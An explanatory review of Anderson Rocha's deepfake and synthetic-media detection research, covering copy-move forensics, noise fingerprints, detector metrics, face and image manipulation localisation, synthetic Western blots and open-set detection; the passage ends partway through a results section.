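# Anderson Rocha's research on detecting deepfakes and synthetic media

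## Who Anderson Rocha is and what a deepfake detector has to do

Anderson Rocha is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on detecting deepfakes and other synthetic media. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording in which a deep neural network has altered or invented a person's face, voice or actions. Synthetic media is a broader term for any image, video, audio or text made wholly or partly by AI, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Rocha is a full professor at the University of Campinas (Unicamp), where he co-founded and coordinates the artificial intelligence laboratory Recod.ai, according to *Anderson de Rezende Rocha*, a profile kept by the São Paulo state research foundation, FAPESP. Most of the detectors he has published are joint work with students and with colleagues abroad, and he is often not the first author.

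Rocha took part in two programmes of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, from 2016 to 2024, according to Unicamp's *Anderson Rocha*. DARPA's *MediFor* describes the goal of the first, Media Forensics (MediFor), as a platform that would automatically detect manipulations, give details of how they were made, and assess the overall integrity of an image or video. Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* lists Rocha among the co-principal investigators of a team from seven universities. The second programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), and Purdue University's *DISCOVER* again names him as a co-principal investigator. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* explains that forgers can often get past statistical tests with little effort, but that generators also make semantic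 mistakes, such as giving a face mismatched earrings. A forger has to get every such detail right, because a defender needs to find only one mistake.

His current project is Horus, which FAPESP funds from June 2024 to May 2029. FAPESP's *Horus* sets out five lines of research:

- robust feature learning, which looks for signals that survive a change of conditions;
- open-set recognition, which deals with kinds of input absent from training;
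- self-supervised learning, which reduces the need for human labels;
- multi-modality learning, which uses images, sound and text together;
- fusion, which combines the outputs of several methods.

These lines serve eight applications. The first two listed are deepfake detection and general synthetic media detection, and the others include detecting forged scientific images and attacks on biometric systems. In *Horus*, his lecture slides on the project, Rocha names four possible responses to synthetic media (standardisation, regulation, technical solutions and technological literacy) and assigns the last two to the project.

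### Detecting edits made by hand

In 2008 several news websites published a doctored photograph of an Iranian missile test as genuine. Someone had covered a failed launch with parts copied from the successful ones. Forensic researchers call this a copy-move forgery, in which the forger copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture to hide or duplicate something. The copying leaves two regions that match too closely, which reveals the forgery.

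*Going deeper into copy-move forgery detection*, by Silva, Carvalho and colleagues (2015), describes an early method from Rocha's laboratory. The method finds distinctive points in an image, pairs those that look alike even after rotation or resizing, and groups the pairs into regions. It then examines those regions at several image scales and takes a vote among the results. In *Behavior Knowledge Space-Based Fusion for Copy-Move Forgery Detection*, Ferreira, Felipussi and colleagues (2016) combined different detectors using something much like a lookup table. Suppose three detectors each return "copied" or "not copied" for a given spot. Their answers can combine in eight ways, and training images with known forgeries are used to measure how often each combination coincides with a real forgery. Agreement between one pair of detectors may deserve more weight than agreement between another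 pair, and the table captures this where a simple vote would not. Ferreira and colleagues calculated these probabilities at several scales, estimated the entries that had no training examples, and turned the result into a map of suspect regions.

None of this helps much with a picture that a model has generated from nothing, because such a picture need not contain a copied patch and has no original underneath it. In *The Age of Synthetic Realities*, a review that Rocha co-wrote, Cardenuto, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the 2008 photograph beside a picture they had made by typing a prompt as simple as "missile test" into the image generator Midjourney. Fusion was the part of the 2016 work that carried over. The review cites that work when recommending that future detectors combine several telltale signs, and Horus has a research line on fusion.

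### A framework for synthetic realities

In the 2023 review, "synthetic realities" are AI creations or augmentations that build a new narrative in context, whether or not they are meant to deceive. One example would be a news story invented by a chatbot, illustrated with a generated photograph and video, and broadcast as fact. The review's examples of AI reshaping reality also include software that makes a speaker on a video call seem to look at the camera. Detecting that AI made something therefore doesn't establish that anyone did wrong. Cardenuto and colleagues write that the need for forensic tools becomes pressing when a creation harms individuals, minorities, human rights or the rule of law.

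They start from the forensic scientist Edmond Locard's principle that every contact leaves a trace. Locard had fingerprints and blood in mind. The review extends the idea to files and proposes looking at any media object in three ways. As a signal, it may contain physical or statistical inconsistencies, for example in its shadows or compression. As a source of information, it has a device, time and place of origin that a fact-checker can try to establish. As a vehicle for ideas, it has a purpose, perhaps as part of a campaign to sway opinion. With the missile photograph, an analyst would look for duplicated smoke, then ask who took the picture and when, and then why someone would add an extra missile.

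Forensic work has mostly focused on the signal, as does most of the discussion of detectors below. This approach would miss an authentic video with a false caption, because the video would pass any test of its pixels.

Cardenuto and colleagues expect Locard's principle to hold for generated media, but this is an empirical question, and better generators and deliberate countermeasures may yet prove them wrong. Rocha was more confident in *Deepfake*, a Pesquisa FAPESP article from the 2022 Brazilian election period, where he described working from the idea that any program leaves some noise behind.

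### How generators work and why they leave traces

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator receives a mix of real photographs and generated pictures and classifies each as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups better, and adjusts the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. If the generator leaves a regularity in its pictures that the discriminator does not detect, nothing in the training removes it. For example, many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in steps, which can leave a faint, evenly spaced pattern known as a checkerboard artefact.

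Diffusion models instead learn to reverse a fixed procedure that gradually adds noise to real images. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes some of it in each of many passes, often guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this kind, reduces computation by working on a compressed version of the image and then expanding it to full size. That expansion can also introduce regular patterns.

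Both kinds of model reproduce the statistics of their training pictures. Neither normally works from an explicit plan of a scene that specifies one sun and a fixed number of fingers per hand, so a generated hand can have convincing skin and an extra finger.

### Visible flaws and noise fingerprints

The review divides the evidence in generated images into two families. The first is visible flaws, such as the six-fingered hand. Cardenuto and colleagues generated it with Midjourney 5.1, then the latest version, using a prompt for a lady's hand with a ring on it. The same model also produced a wheelchair whose seat did not line up with its wheels, a billboard with malformed letters and meaningless text, and a mountain lake that did not reflect one of the clouds above it. Finding some flaws requires measurement. The review describes work by the forensic researcher Hany Farid, who analysed lighting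 and geometry in generated scenes and found local inconsistencies in pictures that were consistent overall.

The review predicts that visible flaws will become rare or imperceptible as generators improve, and says this had already happened with synthetic faces. If it is right, SemaFor's strategy of looking for flaws such as mismatched earrings will become less useful over time. Flawed fakes were still turning up in 2026. Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026) mentions oddly smooth smoke in a video that Recod.ai judged probably fake, and the BBC's *Como detectar um deepfake?* (2026) gives readers clues to look for, though it also describes AI images as increasingly realistic. But these cases can't settle whether the prediction is right, because people are most likely to catch the fakes with glaring flaws.

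Noise fingerprints are the second family. A camera sensor's pixels differ slightly in their response to light, so every photograph from one camera carries the same faint pattern. Analysts recover it by subtracting a smoothed copy of each photograph from the original and averaging what remains over many photographs. In one study the review covers, Marra and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to GAN images and found patterns specific enough to tell one GAN from another. Corvi and colleagues later found abnormal repeating patterns in the output of both GANs and diffusion models. No generator of the time appeared to be completely free of artefacts.

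Ordinary handling can destroy traces that nobody can see. Social media platforms resize and compress images, which makes the patterns harder to detect. Deliberate attacks do more damage. Osakabe and colleagues removed the checkerboard artefacts from a GAN's images by adding a fixed layer at each enlarging and shrinking step, and the accuracy of a detector that had identified fakes fell from 92% to 12%. Cozzolino and colleagues transferred a real camera's noise onto GAN images, so that software attributed the images to that camera. These results are a practical reason to use fusion, because a forger who removes one kind of trace may leave another. The face detector that Rocha published with Chenqi Kong and others in 2022 uses both noise and visible flaws.

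### How researchers train and score a detector

A detector is a model that scores how likely a media file is to be fake. To train one, researchers collect labelled real and fake examples and adjust the network until the fakes tend to score high and the real items low. They keep other examples back for testing. A common choice for face videos is FaceForensics++ (FF++), a dataset of real and manipulated videos at several compression levels, which lets researchers measure how much performance drops when compression removes fine traces of manipulation. Some detectors also perform localisation, which means marking the altered part of an image.

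Somebody has to pick a threshold to turn a detector's scores into verdicts, and the detector then flags every image that scores at or above it as fake. In an invented example with scores between 0 and 1, five real images score 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and five fakes score 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

| Threshold | Real images wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
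| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at which the two rates match, and a lower EER is better. Here it is 20%, at a threshold of 0.50.

The other common measure, AUC, doesn't use a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen real item, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. Five fakes and five real images make 25 pairs. The fake at 0.40 scores below two of the real images and the fake at 0.60 scores below one, so 22 of the 25 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 88%.

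AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when a detector fails in a way that a user would notice at once. Halving all ten scores would leave the AUC at 88%, but a detector with its threshold still at 0.50 would then miss every fake. Neither measure reflects how common fakes are. If a newsroom receives 1,000 videos, 10 of them fake, a detector that misclassifies 20% of fake videos and 20% of real ones will catch about 8 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 198 real videos.

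All these figures also depend on which fakes are in the test. Closed-set detection assumes that the fakes a detector meets in use were made with methods seen in training. Rocha told Pesquisa FAPESP that developers program a detector to look for the errors a known deepfake tool leaves. These traces are much harder to find when the tool is unknown, he said, and new tools keep appearing. Open-set detection is meant to work on fakes made with methods that were not in the training data. One approach, which the 2023 review recommends, is to model what authentic media look like and search for departures from that. The review draws on a 2012 paper on open-set recognition that Rocha wrote with Walter Scheirer and others.

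Researchers measure how well a detector works on unfamiliar data with a cross-dataset test, in which they train it on one dataset, such as FF++, and test it on another. Suppose that fakes from a new generator score 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75 on the invented detector, while the real images score as before. Only 15 of the 25 pairs are now in the right order, so the AUC drops from 88% to 60%. At the old threshold of 0.50, the detector misses three of the five fakes. In a real test, the cause of such a drop is harder to identify, because the second dataset usually differs in its cameras, people and compression as well as its fakes.

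## Finding traces in faces and pixels

*Detect and Locate* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that uses both noise and visible flaws to detect altered faces and map the altered region. Chenqi Kong, then a doctoral student at City University of Hong Kong, led the work, and Rocha was one of five co-authors. The journal version came out in 2022.

### From a face to a verdict and a map

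The input is a single face, cropped from a video frame with a small margin around it. It enters Xception, an image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs. Each layer of the network produces grids of numbers called feature maps. Early layers respond to fine detail such as edges, and deep layers respond to larger structures such as an eye or a jaw. The detector passes the feature maps from all three of its chosen depths to both of its branches.

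The semantic branch estimates the probability that each small area of the face has been manipulated. Its training labels come from FF++, whose fake videos include masks that mark the altered area. Most manipulation programs blend a new face into an existing background, so there is usually a definite region to find.

The noise branch estimates the faint noise, or grain, in the image of the face. Kong and colleagues compute the training target for this branch with a standard denoising filter. They expected manipulation to make the noise inside the altered region differ from the noise around it. In their measurements, the noise in real faces had a much lower mean and variance than in fakes from any of the four programs in FF++.

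To classify the face, the network stacks the deepest features from both branches and multiplies them, position by position, by the predicted mask, so areas with a mask value near 0 contribute almost nothing and areas near 1 keep their full strength. A classifier turns the result into a score. To produce the map, the network enlarges the masks from the three depths to the size of the face and adds them together with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, giving the largest weight to the deepest layer.

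Training adjusts the network to reduce one number, the loss:

total loss = verdict loss + λ₁ × noise loss + λ₂ × mask loss

The verdict loss is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A fake that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and a fake that scores 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The mask loss applies the same formula to every pixel of the three predicted masks. The noise loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted noise maps and the ones from the filter. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the noise and mask losses.

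### How well the face detector worked

FF++ has 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes made with four manipulation programs. Deepfakes and FaceSwap replace one person's face with another's, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change a person's expression. On lightly compressed test videos from FF++, the detector's AUC was 99.77% and its accuracy 98.40%. On heavily compressed test videos, AUC fell to 87.10% and accuracy to 84.84%. Rocha gave Pesquisa FAPESP somewhat different figures in 2022, 95% for higher-resolution videos and 88% for low-resolution ones.

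The accuracy on heavily compressed faces is less impressive than it looks. Kong and colleagues report that a version without the noise branch was 84.56% accurate, wrongly flagging 44% of real faces and missing 8% of fakes. The paper's breakdown of the data lists equal numbers of real and fake faces, but these figures are consistent only if four in five of the test faces were fake. A detector that called every face fake would then be right 80% of the time.

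The map was more convincing, as the predicted and true regions had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.93 on lightly compressed faces and 0.84 on heavily compressed ones. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match. The team also trained the network on entirely generated faces and on faces with altered hair or glasses, and it classified 99% of pixels correctly in that test.

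Most of the improvement over plain Xception came from the masks. On heavily compressed faces, Xception alone had an AUC of 84.38%. Adding the semantic branch raised this to 86.87%, and adding both branches raised it only slightly more, to 87.10%. With the noise branch alone, the AUC fell to 82.15%, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the loss of image information when the network concentrates on noise.

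For the cross-dataset test, they trained the detector on real videos and Deepfakes videos from FF++ and tested it on Celeb-DF, DFD, DFDC and DeepfakeTIMIT. The AUC had been above 99% on FF++, but on the new data it ranged from 47% to 76%, with an average of 63.00%. The average EER was 41%. The average AUC was still the highest among the methods they compared, and plain Xception averaged 56.28%.

Rocha told Pesquisa FAPESP that the team had trained the algorithm without assuming any knowledge of the program used to make a fake. The cross-dataset results show that its performance still depended on the fakes it had trained on. He said the next step was to test it on more programs, and the paper also leaves unseen manipulations to future work. Diniz and Rocha later reused the network in a system designed to address unseen manipulations.

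### How a camera ties pixels together

Kong, Luo and colleagues, again including Rocha, turned from faces to photographs in general in *Pixel-Inconsistency Modeling for Image Manipulation Localization* (2023). Their method relies on a pattern that arises inside the camera. A typical sensor has a coloured filter over each pixel, so each pixel records only one colour. Software then estimates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step known as demosaicing.

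In this invented example, the numbers are green values. The sensor recorded red or blue in the other cells, and the question marks mark two green values that the camera has to fill in.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | 40 | | 48 | |
| Row 2 | 42 | ? | 46 | ? | 50 |
| Row 3 | | 44 | | 52 | |

A simple camera would fill each gap by averaging the four nearest green values. The left-hand gap becomes (40 + 42 + 46 + 44) / 4 = 43, and the right-hand gap becomes 49. Every filled-in pixel in the photograph follows this rule but recorded pixels need not, so the two kinds alternate in a regular pattern that is invisible to the eye.

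Suppose a forger pastes part of another picture over columns 4 and 5. Column 4 now reads 60, 70, 64 from top to bottom, and the middle value in column 5 is 66. The four neighbours of the 70 average 59, so the rule fails there by 11, though it still holds for the 43. Material pasted from another photograph may have its own alternation, which need not line up with its new surroundings. Kong and colleagues say the inconsistency is most prominent along the boundary of an edit.

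### Learning the pattern without the filter layout

Many earlier methods needed to know how the camera's filters were arranged. These arrangements vary, and modern cameras fill in colours by rules more complicated than simple averaging. Kong and colleagues therefore let a network learn the relationships from examples. The network divides a 512-by-512-pixel image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and processes them in two streams.

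One operation in the local stream subtracts the central value from each surrounding one, multiplies each difference by a weight, and adds the results. With four equal weights of ¼, this gives 0 for the 43 in the example and −11 for the 70. The real network learns its weights in training and applies the operation to features of whole blocks, so researchers don't have to specify the averaging rule or the filter layout.

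The global stream handles relationships over longer distances. It goes through the blocks in reading order and describes each one using only that block and those before it. Part of the network then rebuilds the picture from these descriptions, which makes them more likely to capture how pixels depend on one another. Other modules merge the two streams, giving more weight to the more useful features, and produce separate maps of the edited region and its boundary.

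The loss has four terms. Two are cross-entropies, one for the region map and one for the boundary map. A reconstruction term measures the absolute difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one. A compactness term divides the square of the predicted region's perimeter by 4π times its area. That ratio is 1 for a circle and higher for a ragged shape, so the term discourages scattered specks.

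The team also made extra training forgeries from real photographs. They altered a copy of a photograph by blurring it, compressing it, adding noise or shuffling its colour channels, then combined the foreground of one version with the background of the other. The scene still makes sense, so the network can find the edit only from the pixels. In a partial version of the network, these forgeries raised the average score on unfamiliar datasets from 0.220 to 0.260, while conventional variations on the training images raised it to 0.233.

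Those are F1 scores, which combine the share of marked pixels that were altered with the share of altered pixels that the method marked. If both shares were one third, the F1 score would be 0.33.

### Scores on unfamiliar photographs

Kong and colleagues trained the full network on CASIAv2, a collection of real and edited photographs, and tested it on 11 other collections. Its average F1 score was 0.333, with scores ranging from 0.155 on a dataset called IFC to 0.680 on one called Columbia. The best of the 16 rival methods, TruFor, which combines visible content with a learned noise fingerprint, averaged 0.310 after training on the same data. The new network did better on inpainting, in which software fills a hole in a picture, with an average F1 of 0.649 across 11 inpainting techniques.

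The maps can help show where a suspicious photograph was edited, but the method's verdicts on whole images are much less useful. The team based each verdict on the highest value in the map. On four test datasets with equal numbers of real and edited images, the verdicts had F1 scores between 0.651 and 0.669, while calling every image edited would give 0.667. These results give little reason to trust the method to tell whether an image was edited. Recod.ai later used the method on a video from Haifa.

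Partly with social media compression in mind, Kong and colleagues tested their method on one dataset under six disturbances, including changes in brightness, added noise and JPEG2000 compression, but not resizing. Their method kept the highest AUC at every level of severity. They argue that a disturbance applied evenly across a picture preserves the contrast between edited and unedited areas.

Their own results on AutoSplice, a set of photographs with AI-generated edits, are less reassuring. It comes at three levels of ordinary JPEG quality, on a scale where 100 is the best.

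| JPEG quality | AUC, pixel-inconsistency method | AUC, TruFor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| 90 | 85.2% | 81.8% |
| 75 | 72.9% | 82.0% |

The pixel-inconsistency method lost 21 points between the best and worst quality, while TruFor lost less than one. Kong and colleagues credit TruFor's result to a noise extractor trained on a large amount of extra data. Some noise traces evidently survive this much compression, but most of those their own network had learned did not. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that detection fails if someone deliberately disguises the demosaicing traces.

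The method looks for places where editing broke the pattern left by a camera, which is a problem for wholly generated images because they have no such pattern to break. It is unclear from the paper how the method performs on them, since its tests on AI content all use photographs in which a model generated only part of the scene. On two small sets of these photographs, made with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, F1 was 0.357 and 0.288.

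Newer methods have higher reported scores. *PUMA* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.679 on the copy-move dataset COVERAGE, compared with 0.251 for the 2023 method. The two tests are not equivalent, since TruFor scores 0.457 on COVERAGE in the newer comparison and 0.280 in the older one. For AI-generated edits, *Impostor* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.820 on AutoSplice for a network that combines scene content with pixel traces. Kong and colleagues used other measures on that dataset, so the size of the advance is unclear.

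Image quality still affects how well the newer methods work. *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) finds that blur reduces performance more than added noise or JPEG compression does, because blur removes the fine detail at the edge of an edit.

### AI-generated Western blots

Some of the forgeries that Rocha's group studies are scientific images, such as pictures of Western blots, a laboratory test for proteins. Researchers separate the proteins in a sample by size, transfer them to a membrane and make them visible as dark bands, then publish a picture of the bands as evidence. The pictures are simple, grey and blurry, so they are easy to generate and hard to check by eye.

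*Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images* (2021) describes a dataset built to study the problem. Sara Mandelli of the Polytechnic University of Milan led the work, with Cozzolino and Rocha among the 11 authors, and the journal version followed in 2022. The team cut 14,200 real squares from 284 blot images and generated 24,000 synthetic ones, 6,000 each from three GANs (Pix2pix, CycleGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA) and one diffusion model.

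No detector in the study was trained on synthetic blots. One, a binary classifier, had learned to tell real pictures of ordinary things, such as animals and objects, from GAN-generated ones, and had never seen a blot. The alternative, a one-class detector, learned only from real blots and flagged anything unusual. The 2023 review recommends this approach for unfamiliar fakes. The one-class detector first removes the smooth part of the image, then counts how often each pair of grey levels occurs a fixed distance apart and summarises the counts in a few measures of texture.

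Both detectors worked well on untouched images. Mandelli and colleagues then shrank the images to half size and enlarged them again, or saved them as JPEGs at quality 80, without retraining the detectors. The table gives the AUCs.

| Generator | Binary: untouched | Binary: resized | Binary: JPEG | One-class: untouched | One-class: resized | One-class: JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix | 95.9% | 50.3% | 68.7% | 92.3% | 65.9% | 56.3% |
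| CycleGAN | 92.1% | 61.3% | 51.2% | 96.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 91.5% | 64.0% | 72.2% | 90.4% | 71.9% | 83.9% |
| Diffusion model | 96.1% | 20.1% | 56.4% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 94.1% |

Resizing sharply reduced performance in every case except the one-class detector on diffusion images. The binary classifier's 20.1% on those images means it usually ranked real blots as more suspicious than fakes. The one-class figures also somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because they come from the texture measures that worked best for each generator, and an analyst with an unknown image could not choose them that way.

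In *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution* (2024), João Cardenuto of Recod.ai led Mandelli and other colleagues in a study that also aimed to identify which model had generated an image. They had in mind paper mills, organisations that produce fraudulent research articles in bulk, which investigators might track by the models the mills use. Because a false accusation could seriously harm an author, the team wanted evidence that an analyst could explain.

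Cardenuto and colleagues rely mainly on repeating patterns such as the checkerboard artefact. In Pix2pix and CycleGAN, the checkerboard appears because the enlarging step lays down patches three pixels wide at intervals of two pixels, so the patches overlap. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating waves, shows the checkerboard as bright peaks whose arrangement differs between generators. They divided each image's noise into small squares and averaged the squares' Fourier transforms. The bands in the image differ from square to square, so they tend to average out, while the generator's pattern remains. They also applied a Fourier transform to the counts of grey-level pairs.

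The averaged squares identified the source with a balanced accuracy of 99.6% when the candidates were real blots and the four known generators. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for each class, so imbalances in the data do not inflate it. In the open-set test, the detector trained only on real blots and had to separate real from synthetic without naming a source. The real blots in training and testing also came from different places, either published articles or raw laboratory files. The best balanced accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Cardenuto and colleagues call this an upper bound because they chose the threshold that gave the best result.

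In a related study without Rocha, *Localization of Synthetic Manipulations in Western Blot Images*, Manjunath, Negroni and colleagues (2024) examined blots that are only partly synthetic. They scored small patches separately and combined the scores into a heatmap of the generated areas.

These detectors have since done badly on images from a new generator. In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) modified StyleGAN2 so that a user can set the position of the bands and the look of the background separately. They then tested Cardenuto's published code on the generated images in all 120 of its configurations. The median balanced accuracy was 49.51%, about the same as guessing, and only four configurations exceeded 60%. StyleGAN2 was one of the four generators in the 2024 study, so defeating the method did not require an entirely new kind of model. Manjunath's detector scored the new fakes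 much like real blots.

General-purpose detectors and people had trouble too. Shao and colleagues tried six detectors on 360 fakes that they had checked for plausibility. The best one caught 19% of them but also flagged 34% of the real blots that a laboratory had supplied for comparison. Three experts, two of them molecular biologists, missed 81.3% of the 75 fakes they examined. The team also submitted a few examples to Proofig and ImageTwin, two services that journals use to screen figures, and neither reported any AI-generated images.

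## Detecting fakes from generators not seen in training

The Western blot detectors failed even on images from a modified version of a familiar generator. Detectors of fake faces have a similar weakness, which more training data can't fully fix. New generators appear so quickly that training a model on all of them is virtually impossible, according to *Enhancing abnormality identification* (2026).

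### Where detectors go wrong on new fakes

In *Open-Set Deepfake Detection*, Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured the problem before proposing a remedy. Chenqi Kong, by then at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, led the work, and Rocha was one of the eight authors. The journal version came out in March 2026.

The team trained three standard networks, Xception, EfficientNet-B4 and ViT-B, on FF++. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They then tested the networks on four other collections of real and fake faces: the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset (DFDC), DeeperForensics-1.0 (DFR), WildDeepfake (WDF) and Face Forensics in the Wild (FFIW). All three networks still recognised most real faces but classified many fakes as real, so their false negative rates were much higher than their false positive rates. The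 table gives their AUCs on single frames.

| Test dataset | Xception | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFDC | 64.5% | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| DFR | 91.9% | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| WDF | 68.9% | 67.9% | 75.3% |
| FFIW | 77.6% | 70.0% | 68.5% |

A badly placed threshold can't explain these results, because AUC doesn't use one.

Kong and colleagues also plotted how ViT-B represents faces internally. Real faces from FF++ and Celeb-DF were close together, while the Celeb-DF fakes were far from every kind of fake in FF++. So real faces vary fairly little between datasets, while fakes vary a lot. Two possible responses are to model real faces closely and reject anything that doesn't fit, or to make the fakes used in training more varied, and Rocha has worked on both.

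### Fitting a model to real faces

In *Open-Set Deepfake Detection to Fight the Unknown*, Michael Diniz and Rocha tried to model real faces. They presented the work in 2024 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. Diniz belongs to Recod.ai and the Federal Institute of São Paulo.

Their system reuses the *Detect and Locate* network to turn each face into a feature vector, a list of 2,912 numbers. They trained the network with an added triplet loss, which compares three faces at a time: an anchor, a second face of the same class (real or fake) and a third of the opposite class.

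triplet loss = max(distance to same class − distance to opposite class + margin, 0)

Suppose the anchor is at a distance of 0.9 from the face of its own class and 0.7 from the face of the other class, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is 0.4, so training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the mismatched pair apart. Once the mismatched face is farther from the anchor than the matching face by at least the margin, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing more from that triplet. Hard mining therefore selects difficult triplets, such as one with a fake that lies very close to a real face.

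The next stage fits a one-class model to the feature vectors of real faces alone, and Diniz and Rocha tried three kinds. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the real faces. An isolation forest cuts up the data at random and flags a point as unusual if a few cuts separate it from the rest. An extreme value machine uses the statistics of extreme distances to estimate how far a face can lie from known examples before it probably doesn't belong with them.

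The ordinary closed-set version of the network had an AUC of 99.46% on heavily compressed FF++ faces and 76.23% on DFD, a dataset from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. Diniz and Rocha report that triplet loss with hard mining outperformed the closed-set approach. Lopes, Laroca and Grégio (2026) put the system's AUC above 0.80 in *Além do Desempenho*, a Brazilian review of deepfake detectors, but don't say on which dataset. If they mean DFD, the improvement was at least about four points, which is useful but still leaves a large gap from the FF++ result.

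Compressing the 2,912 numbers into a shorter list with a technique called UMAP did not help, and neither did fine-tuning the network on real faces.

One of the baseline figures must be wrong. The slides give an AUC of 99.46% and an EER of 0.29 for FF++. At that EER, 29% of fakes score below the threshold and 29% of real faces score at or above it. Every pairing of those fakes with those real faces is in the wrong order, and these make up 0.29 × 0.29, or 8.4%, of all pairs, so the AUC could be no higher than 91.6%. An AUC of 99.46% allows an EER of at most 7.3%, so 0.29 may be a slip for 0.029. The AUC is also surprisingly high, since *Detect and Locate* gave 87.10% for the same network on heavily compressed faces.

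Only the one-class stage had no prior exposure to fakes, although Lopes and colleagues describe the system that way. Diniz and Rocha trained the network that produces the feature vectors on all of FF++, including its fakes, so the real test on unfamiliar fakes was DFD. Even on DFD, the system had some advantage, because the data for training and validating the one-class stage included real faces from that dataset.

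Other work follows the idea more strictly. *µFlow*, a 2026 detector from a team without Rocha, is trained only on real images, without even simulated fakes. In *Autoencoders for Open-Set Presentation Attack Detection*, Bastos, George and colleagues (2026), including Rocha, trained a network only to reconstruct genuine faces. Their study addresses the related problem of face anti-spoofing, which involves detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system, for instance by holding up a photograph.

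### Training a small part of a large network

Kong and colleagues took the other approach and trained on both real faces and fakes. Their detector, OSDFD (Open-Set DeepFake Detection), starts from a ViT-B already trained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team froze all 85.8 million of its weights and trained only small inserted modules, which have 1.34 million weights. Retraining the whole model on FF++ could have replaced what it had learned about natural images with the quirks of four manipulation programs.

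Some of these modules use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. ViT-B describes each patch of the face with a list of 768 numbers, *h*. To relate the patches to one another, it multiplies these lists by matrices of 768 by 768 numbers. LoRA leaves each such matrix, *W*, as it was and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

output = *hW* + *hAB*

*A* has 768 rows and 8 columns, and *B* has 8 rows and 768 columns. Training therefore adjusts 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2% as many. However, the correction can change the output in only eight independent directions, which limits how far the network can drift from its original training.

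LoRA helps the network compare distant parts of a face. For fine detail, Kong and colleagues added a second kind of module built around central difference convolution, the same subtract-and-weight operation as in their work on edited photographs. In symbols, with *x*c as the central value and *x*i as each neighbour:

output = sum of *w*i × (*x*i − *x*c)

If all nine values in a 3-by-3 window are 50, every neighbour's difference from the centre is zero, so the output is zero whatever the weights. Suppose the right-hand column changes to 90 and each of the eight neighbours has a weight of ⅛. Three of the differences are then 40, and the output is 3 × 40 / 8 = 15. The module therefore outputs zero for flat areas and responds to edges, including the boundary where a program has blended a new face into a frame. In OSDFD, the values are the network's internal features, and training sets the weights.

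These savings apply only to training. A face must still pass through the whole frozen network as well as the new modules, so processing one took 6.4 milliseconds on the team's graphics processor, compared with 5.1 for plain ViT-B.

### Mixing forgery styles

OSDFD also creates new variations on its training fakes. Kong and colleagues assume that each manipulation program has its own style, which shows up in the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of each feature across the image. During training they pair a fake from one program with a fake from another and blend these statistics:

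new value = γ × (old value − μ₁) / σ₁ + η

γ = δσ₁ + (1 − δ)σ₂

η = δμ₁ + (1 − δ)μ₂

The subscript 1 marks the original fake and 2 its partner, and δ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature of a Face2Face fake has the values 2 and 6 at two positions, so its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. The same feature in a FaceSwap fake has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. With δ at 0.5, γ is 3, η is 7, and the two values become 4 and 10. The second position still has the higher value, so the layout of the face is preserved, but the feature's mean and standard deviation now match neither program's. The value of δ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends are much closer to one style than the other.

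The mixing is applied with a 50% chance at each training step and is off when the detector is in use. It is not applied to real faces, in line with the finding that they change little between datasets.

The training loss adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy:

single-centre loss = *D*real + max(*D*real − *D*fake + 0.01, 0)

*D*real is the average distance of real faces from their common centre, and *D*fake is the average distance of fakes from that centre. Training gathers the real faces into a tight cluster and keeps the fakes outside it.

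### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Kong and colleagues built one version of OSDFD on ViT-B and another on CLIP, a larger network trained on images paired with text. They trained both on FF++ and tested them on six other datasets, scoring each video by averaging the scores of its frames. The ViT-B version had an average AUC of 86.56%, up from 77.77% for plain ViT-B. The CLIP version reached 90.17%, up from 85.83% for plain CLIP. The table compares the CLIP version with Forensics Adapter, a rival detector also built on CLIP.

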